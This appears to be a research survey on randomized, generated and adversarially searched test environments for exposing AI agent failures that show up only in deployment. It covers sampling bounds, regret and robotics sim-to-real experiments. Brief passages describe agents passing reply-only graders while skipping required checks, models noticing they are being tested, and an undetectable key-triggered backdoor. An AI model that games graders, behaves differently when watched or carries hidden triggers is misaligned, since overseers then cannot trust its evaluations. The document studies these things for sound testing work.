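# Randomizing test environments to find agent failures that appear only in deployment

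## Why agents pass tests and fail in use, and how varied environments might help

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps by repeatedly reading something about its surroundings, acting, and reading the result. A software agent is built around a language model and acts through tools such as database queries, web pages and payment services. Before release, developers usually test the agent in an artificial environment, with invented customers and stand-ins for the real tools. Agents that do well there can still fail with real customers. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward) faced a similar problem earlier. They responded by varying the environment at random, generating variations with a program, or searching for versions in which the agent fails.

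A customer-service agent that issues refunds makes a good running example, partly because companies already use such agents. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese company Meituan runs for food-delivery customers in seven regions. It looks up orders, pays compensation, issues refunds and hands some cases to staff.

### The agent loop

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small refund desk. Its written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, check eligibility, either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a human, and reply using only what the earlier steps support. An agent at this desk works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the customer's message or a tool's output, and chooses an action, which is a tool call with its arguments filled in. The environment executes the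 call and may change as a result (for example, the customer now has the money), which produces the next observation. When the case closes, a grader (code, another model or a person) scores the run.

Reinforcement learning researchers model this as a Markov decision process. In state *s*, the agent takes action *a*. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives the score. The agent sees only an observation of the state. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what is hidden from a tool-using agent: what the user actually wants, how each tool works, and whether each service is healthy.

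Test and reality can differ in any of the four parts. The failures in this table are invented, one for each part.

| Part of the loop | In the test | In real use | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write full English sentences | A customer writes in Chinese | Enters the refund reason in Chinese, and the payment system rejects it |
| Action | One refund tool | Two tools with nearly the same name | Picks the one that issues store credit |
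| Transition | The payment service answers at once | The service pays, then times out | Tries again and pays twice |
| Reward | The grader reads only the final reply | The company needs the refund to be owed | Skips the eligibility check and still gets full marks |

The last row is more plausible than it may look. Mohammadi planted faults of this sort in correct runs of a scripted agent and asked language models to spot them. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. For those four, a model that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs.

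The mismatch can also come from a fault in the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports an audit of 34 tools in four benchmarks, which confirmed seven defects. The clearest case is a clinical benchmark in which a tool returns a message that each change to a record succeeded, although the tool is designed to change nothing. The grader then treats that message as evidence of success.

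### Deployment-only failures

A deployment-only failure is one that occurs in real use but did not occur in testing before release. Whether a failure fits this definition depends on the tests as well as the agent, so better tests can reveal the same failure before release. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) documents a run in which a retail agent passed all ten of its builder's checks, then failed two-fifths of a held-out suite on branches of the store's policy that the ten checks did not cover.

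More checks do not help if they repeat the programmer's mistake. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests, which automatically check single pieces of code. One component looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it in a fourth. The component ran in a degraded mode for five days while every test passed, because the test files were where the programmer had assumed they would be. People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. That share is weak evidence about failures in general, since Wu counted only incidents in which the automatic indicators had shown no problem.

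Meituan's figures come closer to a measurement. The company trained its own model on past conversations to replace GPT-5.4. The first version passed 93.0% of 559 simulated cases, up from 79.0% before training, but its live satisfaction ratings were 4.6 points below those of GPT-5.4 over the same two weeks. The second version scored 93.1% in simulation, and the live gap widened to 8.0 points. The sixth scored 94.1% in simulation, lower than three earlier versions, but matched GPT-5.4 in live ratings. Ratings were sparse, so the exact sizes of the live gaps are not very reliable. The simulation did rank the first version below GPT-5.4, which scored 96.8%. It was much less useful for comparing versions with each other, because their scores differed by at most about two points in simulation but by almost ten in live ratings relative to GPT-5.4.

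### Context and scale

Context-dependent failures occur only under particular conditions in the environment. One example is the refund agent that pays twice when the payment service times out after paying. A tester could run a million conversations with a working payment service and never see this fault, but might see it on the first try after deliberately breaking the service.

Scale-dependent failures appear only when there is more of something than the test contained, and "more" has three senses.

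A language model's output varies from run to run, even on the same input, so a rare failure may appear only after many runs. Suppose the refund agent approves an ineligible claim once in 20,000 conversations. A test of 500 conversations will very probably miss the failure, while a company with 20,000 conversations a day will see it about once a day. Much more common failures also become a bigger problem when a company needs every run to succeed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

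Some failures appear only when several copies of an agent run at once. Suppose a customer complains by both chat and email, and a different copy handles each message. Both copies look up the order before either has issued a refund, so each issues one and the customer is paid twice. Each copy acted correctly on what it had observed, so a test with one copy cannot show the failure.

*Long tasks.* The agent works through a backlog of 300 claims in one session. At the fortieth, it misreads the return window as 60 days instead of 30, writes that in its notes, and applies it to the remaining 260. A test with ten claims would end before this mistake occurs. According to Anthropic's guide, mistakes can spread and compound because an agent changes its environment and adapts to intermediate results.

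The categories overlap in a way that matters a great deal for testing. A failure that turns up once in 20,000 conversations may come from chance in the model's output, or from a condition that occurs in one conversation out of 20,000 and nearly always makes the agent fail. The two look alike from the outside. But if the tester can set the condition, the second kind becomes easy to find, while the first stays as rare as before. Much of the hope for varied environments depends on most rare failures being of the second kind.

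### Measuring the gap

Robotics calls the difference between performance in a simulator and performance in the world the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the definition over to software agents:

G = (score in test) − (score in real use)

Both scores must come from the same agent and use the same measure. A positive G means that the agent scores higher in the test than in use. G cannot be calculated from Meituan's figures, because one is a pass rate and the other is a star rating.

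*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring G. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks, a role that a language model normally plays. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks, which makes G as large as 14 points. The simulated customers were easier to serve, giving their details up front and rarely losing patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of human turns. The participants were paid volunteers following a written role, so the gap with real customers could be larger or smaller. The automatic grader's rewards also often differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be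 successful, and a third of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes.

G is of limited use here because it is an average. A failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations changes G by 0.005 percentage points, however much money the failure costs. Two agents with a G of zero may also fail in completely different ways after release.

### Three ways to vary an environment

Domain randomization randomly sets features of the test environment for each run, within ranges the tester chooses. In robotics, these features include surface texture, mass, friction and sensor noise. For the refund agent, they might include the customer's language and spelling, the age of the order, the number of similar tools available and how often the payment service times out. One run might combine a misspelt complaint in Portuguese with a slow payment service. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) applies the idea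 to models that find buttons on a screen, by altering the code of saved web pages and rendering them again. The method can't test conditions outside the chosen ranges, so if the timeout rate is capped at 5%, no run will contain an outage.

Procedural generation uses a program to produce environments or tasks. Mohammadi generates the customers and orders for a refund desk this way, in six scenarios that include expired return windows and orders that belong to somebody else. Meituan's generator works from the company's written policy. Whenever the policy changes, the program lists the decision points, where a fact or an action changes the correct decision, and builds a test case for each. For example, two customers may both complain that their food has not come, when one order is still on its way and the other is recorded as delivered. An agent that replies without looking up the order will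 get at least one of them wrong. The generator can find only decision points that the policy contains, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a large number of cases does not by itself mean good coverage.

Adversarial environment design searches for environments in which a particular agent does badly. For an agent that handles refunds, a search program might try a batch of ordinary cases, keep those in which the agent came closest to issuing a refund it should not, alter them and try again. It might eventually find a case in which a customer has ordered two identical items, has already been refunded for one, and quotes last year's policy. Ranking the cases by regret, the best achievable score minus the agent's score, keeps the search away from cases that no agent could solve. Anthropic does something related when it has language models play difficult users in long, hostile conversations.

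### Training and testing

Roboticists mostly used these methods to train robots. As Zhou, Yuan and colleagues summarise the reasoning, a policy (the rule by which the robot chooses its actions) trained on a wide enough range of conditions is less likely to find the real world outside that range. Training succeeds if the robot works, whereas a test, which leaves the agent unchanged, succeeds if it reveals the failures that would have happened in use without hiding them among failures that would not.

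So good results from training carry over only partly to testing. Unrealistic variation does little harm in training if the robot ends up sturdier, but in a test it produces false alarms, and an engineer has to check each one. A trained policy may also generalise to conditions that were not in its training. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on three kinds of disturbance and saw some improvement on a fourth. In testing, however, a condition that no run contained remains untested. A test also loses much of its value if developers have trained the agent on the same generator. Meituan keeps the failures it trains on separate from the cases it tests with.

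### The proposal to borrow from robotics

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers on software agents are "reinventing the wheel" by treating unreliability as a new problem. They want the field to describe it as a sim-to-real gap, sort failures by the four parts of the loop (observation, action, transition and reward), and adopt remedies from robotics, such as domain randomization. Each part would have its own stress tests. For observation, testers would add typing errors, paraphrases and other languages without changing the correct action. For action, they would add decoy tools. For transition, they would inject timeouts and incomplete responses. Reward problems include faulty graders, but also delays and fees that a business would incur and a test leaves out. The proposal covers both training and testing, but it is a research agenda with no experiments of its own.

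Its main example comes from earlier work on multilingual tool use. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool required English. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo has far less text to learn from. Testing only the languages that seemed hardest might therefore have underestimated the problem, which is a reason to vary a parameter over its whole range.

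Language is an easy case, though, because anyone can list the languages that customers speak. The proposal will work in general only if testers think to vary the conditions that break agents in use. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tie each of their 22 disturbances to a public bug report or a published study, which makes the disturbances realistic but also means that somebody had already run into them. A layer of automatic rules in Wu's system had the same weakness. A review of 15 incidents found that the rules had prevented none in advance, though they could block 87% from recurring. Random combinations of known disturbances may turn up failures that nobody has reported, but it would take experiments to show whether they do so often enough.

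Combinations of test conditions also need to be somewhat realistic. An outage slows the tools and brings in angry customers at the same time. If a tester draws each condition independently with a 1% probability, both occur in only about one run in 10,000. Liu and colleagues list designing tests that reflect such correlations among the most important open problems.

Friction and mass follow known physics, but a refund agent's environment includes people and other companies' software, which are harder to simulate. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that synthetic environments still offer limited scenarios and struggle to approximate real ones. Some developers now use a language model to simulate an agent's tools, which makes environments easy to vary, but according to *EnvSimBench* (2026), nobody had systematically measured how faithful such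 simulations are. Replaying real conversations does not fully solve the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) still has to account for errors from simulated tools separately from errors caused by changes in what users ask.

Varied environments also need a grader that can recognise the failure. Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not distinguish a refund agent that skips the eligibility check from one that makes it if both send the same reply, however many environments are used. The agent also has to behave in the test as it would with a real customer. If a model can tell that it is being tested, odd combinations of parameters may be one of the clues.

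## What theory says about sampling and searching environments

A test of 500 conversations has about a 2.5% chance of catching a mistake that the refund agent makes once in 20,000. In general, if each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, all *n* runs go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 95% chance of catching the failure takes about 3/*p* runs, which is 60,000 for this agent. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes 2,996 runs to catch with 95% probability and 4,606 with 99%. The numbers become impractical when a single failure is very harmful. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million crash-free miles. The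 company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth releasing.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a tester sees no failures in *n* runs. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For an agent, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so a million runs in deployment could produce 3,000 failures.

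The figure of 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate. An agent with 100 clean runs gets a limit ten times higher than one with 1,000, even if the two are equally reliable. For similar reasons, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare options. It adds that combining several such limits into one overall risk compounds the pessimism.

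The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 conversations consist of ten scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the scenario determines whether the agent fails, the tester has made only ten observations, and the upper limit is about 26%.

### When the test draws from the wrong distribution

The 3/*n* limit applies only to conversations drawn the way the test drew them. Suppose the agent always pays twice when the payment service times out after paying. That timeout occurs in one test conversation in 10,000, but in one real conversation in 20, because the real service is overloaded. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the tester would expect at most 3,000 failures in a million real conversations, but the company would get 50,000.

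Srivastava proves that no cleverer analysis of the same test results can fix this. Let a triggering condition occur with probability ε in the test and δ in use, and let *L* be the extra loss it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a safe agent with one that behaves identically except under the trigger. Any method of estimating the real risk from *m* test runs will have, for at least one of the two, an average error of at least

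(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

With the numbers above and *L* = 1, that is about 1.1 percentage points, or 11,000 failures in a million conversations. The result is a worst case because it assumes that the unsafe agent shows no signs of trouble in ordinary conversations. A real agent might show some, for example by handling slow but successful payments badly.

Choosing each run based on earlier results does not always help either. Srivastava constructs triggers with no pattern, so every new run has the same small chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. Search methods depend on faults having a pattern. Most faults in software agents probably do (an agent that mishandles a timeout of 31 seconds is likely to mishandle one of 32), but a deliberately planted fault need not. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could misbehave on every input in deployment,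 where the environment contains a secret key, while no efficient tester without the key could tell it from a safe model.

### Average score, worst score and regret

To vary conditions deliberately, the tester needs to separate what is fixed about an environment from what can change. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) does this with an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, observations, transitions and rewards of the ordinary agent loop, plus free parameters θ, whose possible values form a set Θ. For the refund desk, θ might hold the customer's language, the number of similar tools and the behaviour of the payment service. Fixing θ gives one complete environment. The parameters may also change at every step, so the payment service could fail at step five and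 recover at step nine.

The expected score of policy π in environment θ is *U*(π, θ). There are three common ways to turn these scores into an objective.

| Objective | Value for policy π | Environments it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of *U*(π, θ) over a chosen distribution of θ | Whatever the distribution makes common |
| Worst case | Lowest *U*(π, θ) over all θ | Those in which π scores least |
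| Regret | Largest value of (best achievable score in θ − *U*(π, θ)) | Those in which π falls furthest short of what is possible |

Domain randomization uses the average. An adversarial search can use either of the other two, and the choice matters when no agent could pass in some environments. For example, in one version of the refund desk, the payment service is down throughout, but the grader still requires a completed refund. In another, the service pays the refund and then times out. A careful agent would check the payment record, while the agent under test usually pays again.

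| Environment | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service down throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service pays, then times out | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A worst-case search keeps selecting the first environment because its score of zero is the lowest possible. The worst-case score stays at zero even if the developers fix the double payments completely. A search for regret selects the second environment, and the maximum regret falls from 80 to zero after the fix. The average score, with equal weights, rises from 10 to 50, which reflects the improvement but would not have shown the developers where to look for the problem.

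The tester could instead remove impossible environments before searching. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) searches for low scores and uses hand-written checks to confirm that generated mazes have a solution. A similar script could check that the order exists and that the payment service will eventually respond. These checks do not remove environments that are solvable but very hard. If the best possible score in one environment is 30 and the agent gets 25, a worst-case search will still select it over an environment where the agent gets 40 and the best possible score is 100.

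Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a policy that minimises its maximum regret will succeed in every environment where success is possible. The first condition is that some policy succeeds in all of those environments. The second is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group. The policy that succeeds in all the solvable environments never falls short of the best score by as much as this gap, whereas any policy that fails in one of them falls short there by at least that much.

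Neither the worst-case nor the average objective has this property. The worst-case rule ranks a useless policy that scores 0 in both of two environments above one that scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The average can also favor the wrong policy, as in an example from Dennis and colleagues where one policy scores 75 and succeeds in every environment, while five others average 80 but do not succeed everywhere. With a pass-or-fail grader and an agent that behaves the same way each time, the regret in an environment is 1 if the agent fails where it could have passed, and 0 otherwise.

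The achievable score is hard to determine. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that exact regret requires an optimal policy for each environment, which is generally unavailable. PAIRED, the training method from Dennis and colleagues, substitutes a second agent and rewards it for doing well where the first does badly. The difference between their scores is the estimate of regret. But if both agents make the same mistake, such as paying twice after a timeout, the estimate is zero and the search moves on to other environments. For a software agent, the reference solver could be a different model, a person, or a script with access to the environment's hidden state. Solvers built from similar models may well share mistakes.

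The opposite problem occurs when the script has information the agent can't get. Suppose a customer with two identical orders asks for a refund on "the lamp" and won't answer further questions. The script is given the order the customer means, but the agent can only guess. No agent can reduce its regret to zero both when the customer means the first order and when they mean the second, so the search may keep returning to this case. Monette and colleagues discuss this problem as regret stagnation.

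They also question the earlier guarantees for training, which hold only if the agent and the environment generator reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. When both are neural networks, they may never reach one. Monette and colleagues instead have the adversary adjust the probabilities of a fixed, finite list of environments, and prove that this procedure approaches a local equilibrium. In practice they relax some of the proof's assumptions because the agent then performs better. A tester's problem is easier in one respect, because the agent does not change. But the regret guarantee still assumes that the tester has found the maximum over Θ, which a search that stops early may miss.

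Some training methods avoid the reference solver by scoring an environment as *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the agent's success rate there. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, so training concentrates on what the agent is ready to learn. The score would be a poor guide for testing, because an environment where the agent always fails gets zero, the same as one where it always succeeds.

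### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A successful search proves that a failure can happen. It does not show how often it will, and a search that finds nothing does not justify the 3/*n* limit, because it did not draw its conditions at their real frequencies. Importance sampling recovers a frequency by making failures common in the test and then giving each one less weight. Uesato and colleagues write the estimate as

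estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w*(*x*) over the runs that failed, with *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *x* is the starting condition of a run, *p*(*x*) is its real probability, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the test draws it.

Suppose the payment service times out after paying in one real conversation in 10,000, and the agent then pays again 20% of the time. The true rate of double payment is 20 per million. An ordinary test of 1,000 conversations would have a 2% chance of producing a double payment. The tester instead makes the service time out in half of the 1,000 conversations and sees about 100 double payments. Each double payment gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00002, or 20 per million.

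The estimate will typically be off by about 10%. Plain sampling would need about five million conversations to be as accurate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives the relative error of plain sampling as roughly 1/√(*Nμ*) for *N* simulations and an event of probability *μ*. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 1% would therefore take 10 billion simulations.

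All this depends on knowing *p*(*x*). The next table keeps the same 1,000 conversations and 100 double payments, and changes only what the tester believes about the real service.

| Assumed real timeout rate | Estimated double payments per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 |

The test showed that the agent pays twice in about 20% of timeouts, but the frequency of timeouts has to come from another source. Production logs can supply it for conditions common enough to appear in them, but not for a service that the company hasn't connected yet. The frequency of combinations is even harder to estimate. Outages make customers angry, so a tester who treats outages and angry customers as independent will underestimate how often they occur together, by a factor of up to 100 if each occurs in 1% of conversations.

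Even when *p*(*x*) is known, the tester must decide which conditions to sample most often. Uesato and colleagues show that the tester should ideally sample each condition in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of the agent's failure probability there. Nobody knows those failure probabilities in advance, so they trained a network to predict them from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. Using the predictor, they found a failure with 198 times fewer runs than random testing in simulated driving, and 3,100 times fewer for a simulated humanoid (both figures are medians over five agents). The humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 runs, so random testing could easily have missed the problem. The method works if the early versions fail in ways related to the final one, so the predictor could not learn about a new fault that appeared late in training.

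*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the randomness in a model's own output, which varying the environment does not change. The method keeps the prompt fixed, adjusts a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, samples from the copy and reweights the samples. The weight for a whole output is the product of one ratio per token (a word or piece of a word), so it can become extreme for long outputs. A ratio of only 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. The adjusted copy may also produce the failure mostly in one way and rarely in others, so that a sample of the failure occurring in one of the rarer ways gets an enormous weight and ruins the estimate.

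Yang and colleagues report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, using the same amount of computation, on events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. These events involved the presence of particular tokens, and the largest model studied had 2.6 billion parameters, so the gain for a long agent task is unknown. For GPT-2, estimates of events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

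A software agent combines both kinds of chance, since its output affects what the customer and the tools do next. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that the probability of a whole run of this kind may be impossible to calculate. For example, nobody can calculate the probability that a customer will type a particular complaint, so the tester can't calculate the weight either without simplifying the customer to a few countable features.

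### Conditions outside the chosen ranges

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if the test can draw every condition that both occurs in reality and can make the agent fail. This is called the support condition, because the support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values it can produce. Suppose simulated customers have between one and three past orders, and the agent fails when a customer has more than 50, because the order tool then splits its results over two pages. The test draws such a customer with probability zero, so the detection formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for every *n*. Worst-case and regret searches also miss the failure, because they look for a maximum or minimum inside the same set Θ.

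A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *s* be the share of real conversations that fall outside the tested ranges, and suppose that the test matches reality perfectly inside them. After *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the real failure rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3/*n*

With *s* = 2% and 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 2.3%, or 23,000 failures in a million conversations. A million clean runs would lower it only to 2%. At that point, widening the ranges or having the agent hand unfamiliar cases to a person would help more than adding runs.

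Widening the ranges spreads the same number of runs over more conditions, which makes a narrow failure easier to miss. Suppose the agent fails only when a reply takes between eight and nine seconds. If the test draws delays evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, 29 runs give a 95% chance of hitting that interval at least once. If it draws them evenly between 0 and 100 seconds, the same chance requires 299 runs.

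### What theorems about domain randomization guarantee

The theory of training covers both the support condition and the drawbacks of wide ranges. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of environments from which each training episode draws one at random. They assume that the real environment is an unknown member of this set, that training finds the policy with the best average score, and that the policy can remember earlier events in an episode. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also places the real environment inside the simulator's set.

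Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the best achievable score in the real environment minus the trained policy's score there, which is the policy's regret in that environment. This differs from *G*, which compares one agent's scores in test and in use.

They justify averaging by bounding how far the trained policy can fall below the best score in the real environment. Suppose there are *M* environments, including the real one, and some policy comes within *C* points of the best score in each. The trained policy has the highest average score, so its shortfalls average at most *C* and add up to at most *MC*. No shortfall can be negative, so the one in the real environment is also at most *MC*.

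The remaining work is to show that *C* is small. Memory helps because a policy can use its first steps to identify its environment and then act accordingly. When the environments differ clearly, the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps, *H*. Without that condition, it grows roughly with √*H*, so the loss per step still shrinks as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do better than √*H* in every such case.

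With continuous parameters such as friction, the chance of drawing the real environment exactly is zero. The bound then becomes

gap ≤ *C*/*ν* + *L*ε

where *ν* is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of reality, and *L* now measures how quickly the score changes with distance. If one draw in 1,000 resembles reality, the first term is 1,000 times *C*. Ten independent parameters that each have an even chance of being close enough give a *ν* of one in 1,024. If almost no draws resemble reality, the policy can do about as badly as any policy could.

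These theorems provide limited assurance about a refund agent. They assume that the real environment is in the set and that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected number of steps. Unlike a robot arm, which can move back to where it started, a refund agent often cannot recover money it has paid out. Chen and colleagues show that without the second assumption the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, which is the worst possible rate. The theorems also concern a policy that training has made optimal on average, so they cannot be used to predict how many failures a test of an existing agent will reveal.

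### Combinations of conditions

Ten conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With five values each, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Software testers have long faced this problem, and one of their tools is the covering array, a list of test cases that includes every combination of values for any *t* conditions at least once, where *t* is the array's strength. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate such arrays, including ACTS and PICT. It also requires test cases to respect constraints, which for a refund desk would rule out a customer who has no orders but has already received a refund on one.

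For ten two-valued factors, six runs are enough to cover every pair. In this array, 1 means that a condition is present.

| Run | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
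| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. Few runs are needed because each one tests 45 pairs of factors at once. This also helps random testing. If a coin toss sets every factor, 29 runs have at least a 95% chance of covering all four combinations for every pair. Most of the reduction from 1,024 runs therefore comes from covering only pairs, and the rest comes from arranging the runs carefully.

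Covering every pair of factors may not be enough. No run in the table has F1, F2 and F10 all present, so the tests could miss a failure that needs a slow payment service, a second open chat and an expired return window. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) cites empirical studies suggesting that arrays of strength four to six are, in some cases, nearly as effective as testing every combination. An array of strength six needs at least 64 runs for two-valued factors. Evidence from ordinary software cannot settle whether failures of language-model agents also involve so few factors at a time.

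An agent may give different results when the same test is repeated, which ordinary software usually does not. If a pair of conditions makes the agent fail 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 runs containing that pair for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Repeating the six-run array 14 times takes 84 runs, far fewer than 1,024. But the array does not contain conditions in the proportions found in use, so 84 runs without a failure do not show that the failure rate in use is below 3/84.

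The number of combinations multiplies again when timing is included. Treating "the payment service times out" as one factor ignores when the timeout happens. In a ten-step conversation where the service may or may not time out at each step, that one factor has 1,024 versions.

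## Experiments with robots and self-driving vehicles

Trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks them, but simulators are poor copies of the world, so roboticists took up domain randomization. In four projects between 2016 and 2019, a neural network was trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a real machine. The simulated environments varied widely and often looked nothing like reality. These projects were experiments in training, but all four also measured what happened when some of the variation was missing, which helps a tester decide what to vary.

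### Drones and grippers trained without photographs

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) trained a drone's neural network in nine simulated hallways to predict, from a single camera image, how likely each direction of flight was to end in a collision. The simulator placed and pointed the lights at random, covered the walls in anything from carpet to metal, rearranged the furniture, and varied the camera's height and direction. In one real building, the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or about one every 27 metres. In a second building, with narrower corridors and stronger air currents, it collided about every 14 metres.

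To isolate the effect of randomization, Sadeghi and Levine had several networks mark the free space in 620 real images. The network trained on random textures and lighting did better than the networks trained on fixed ones. It also beat a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of one of the buildings in the images, so variety in the training data mattered more than realism.

The drone also flew up a staircase but crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The simulator contained neither stairs nor reflective glass doors, so a tester could not have predicted from the simulated runs which would cause trouble.

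A few months later, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from one webcam image. Every surface in the training images had a random colour, gradient or checked pattern. Up to ten other objects lay on the table, and the number and position of the lights varied. The camera's position varied within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, its angle by up to 0.1 radians (about six degrees) and its field of view by up to 5%. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres in real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

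When Tobin and colleagues left the other objects out of training, the error for an object alone on the table rose only from 1.3 centimetres to 1.5, but with other objects present it rose from 1.8 centimetres to 7.2. A test using only single objects would have missed nearly all of this increase. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference in any of the tests.

### Randomizing the physics

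*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) varied the simulation's physics instead of its appearance. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target. The simulator set 95 parameters at random, including the damping of each joint (between a fifth and 20 times its default), the mass of the puck (100 to 400 grams; the real one weighed about 200) and the height of the table (73 to 77 centimetres). The policy had a memory, so it could infer the puck's properties from the first few movements.

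The policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. It did just as well after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. They then trained more policies, leaving out one source of variation each time.

| Source of variation | Range in training | Real success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | A quarter to 4 times the default | 64% |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 | 48% |
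| Time between actions | 40 milliseconds plus a random delay, averaging 1 to 8 milliseconds | 29% |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each reading's usual spread | 25% |

Each row has only 12 to 27 trials, too few to rank the last two. Surprisingly, though, a few milliseconds of irregular timing seem to have mattered more than a sixteenfold range of masses.

A policy with no memory, trained without randomization, failed all ten of its real-world trials. The fair comparison is with another memoryless policy, trained with randomized physics, that succeeded in 67% of 12 trials.

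### Ranges that widen automatically

Peng and colleagues set their ranges by hand, which becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works like this:

1. Set every parameter to a value measured on the real robot, so that there is only one environment.
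2. Pick a parameter and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the others at random from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches, up to 50.
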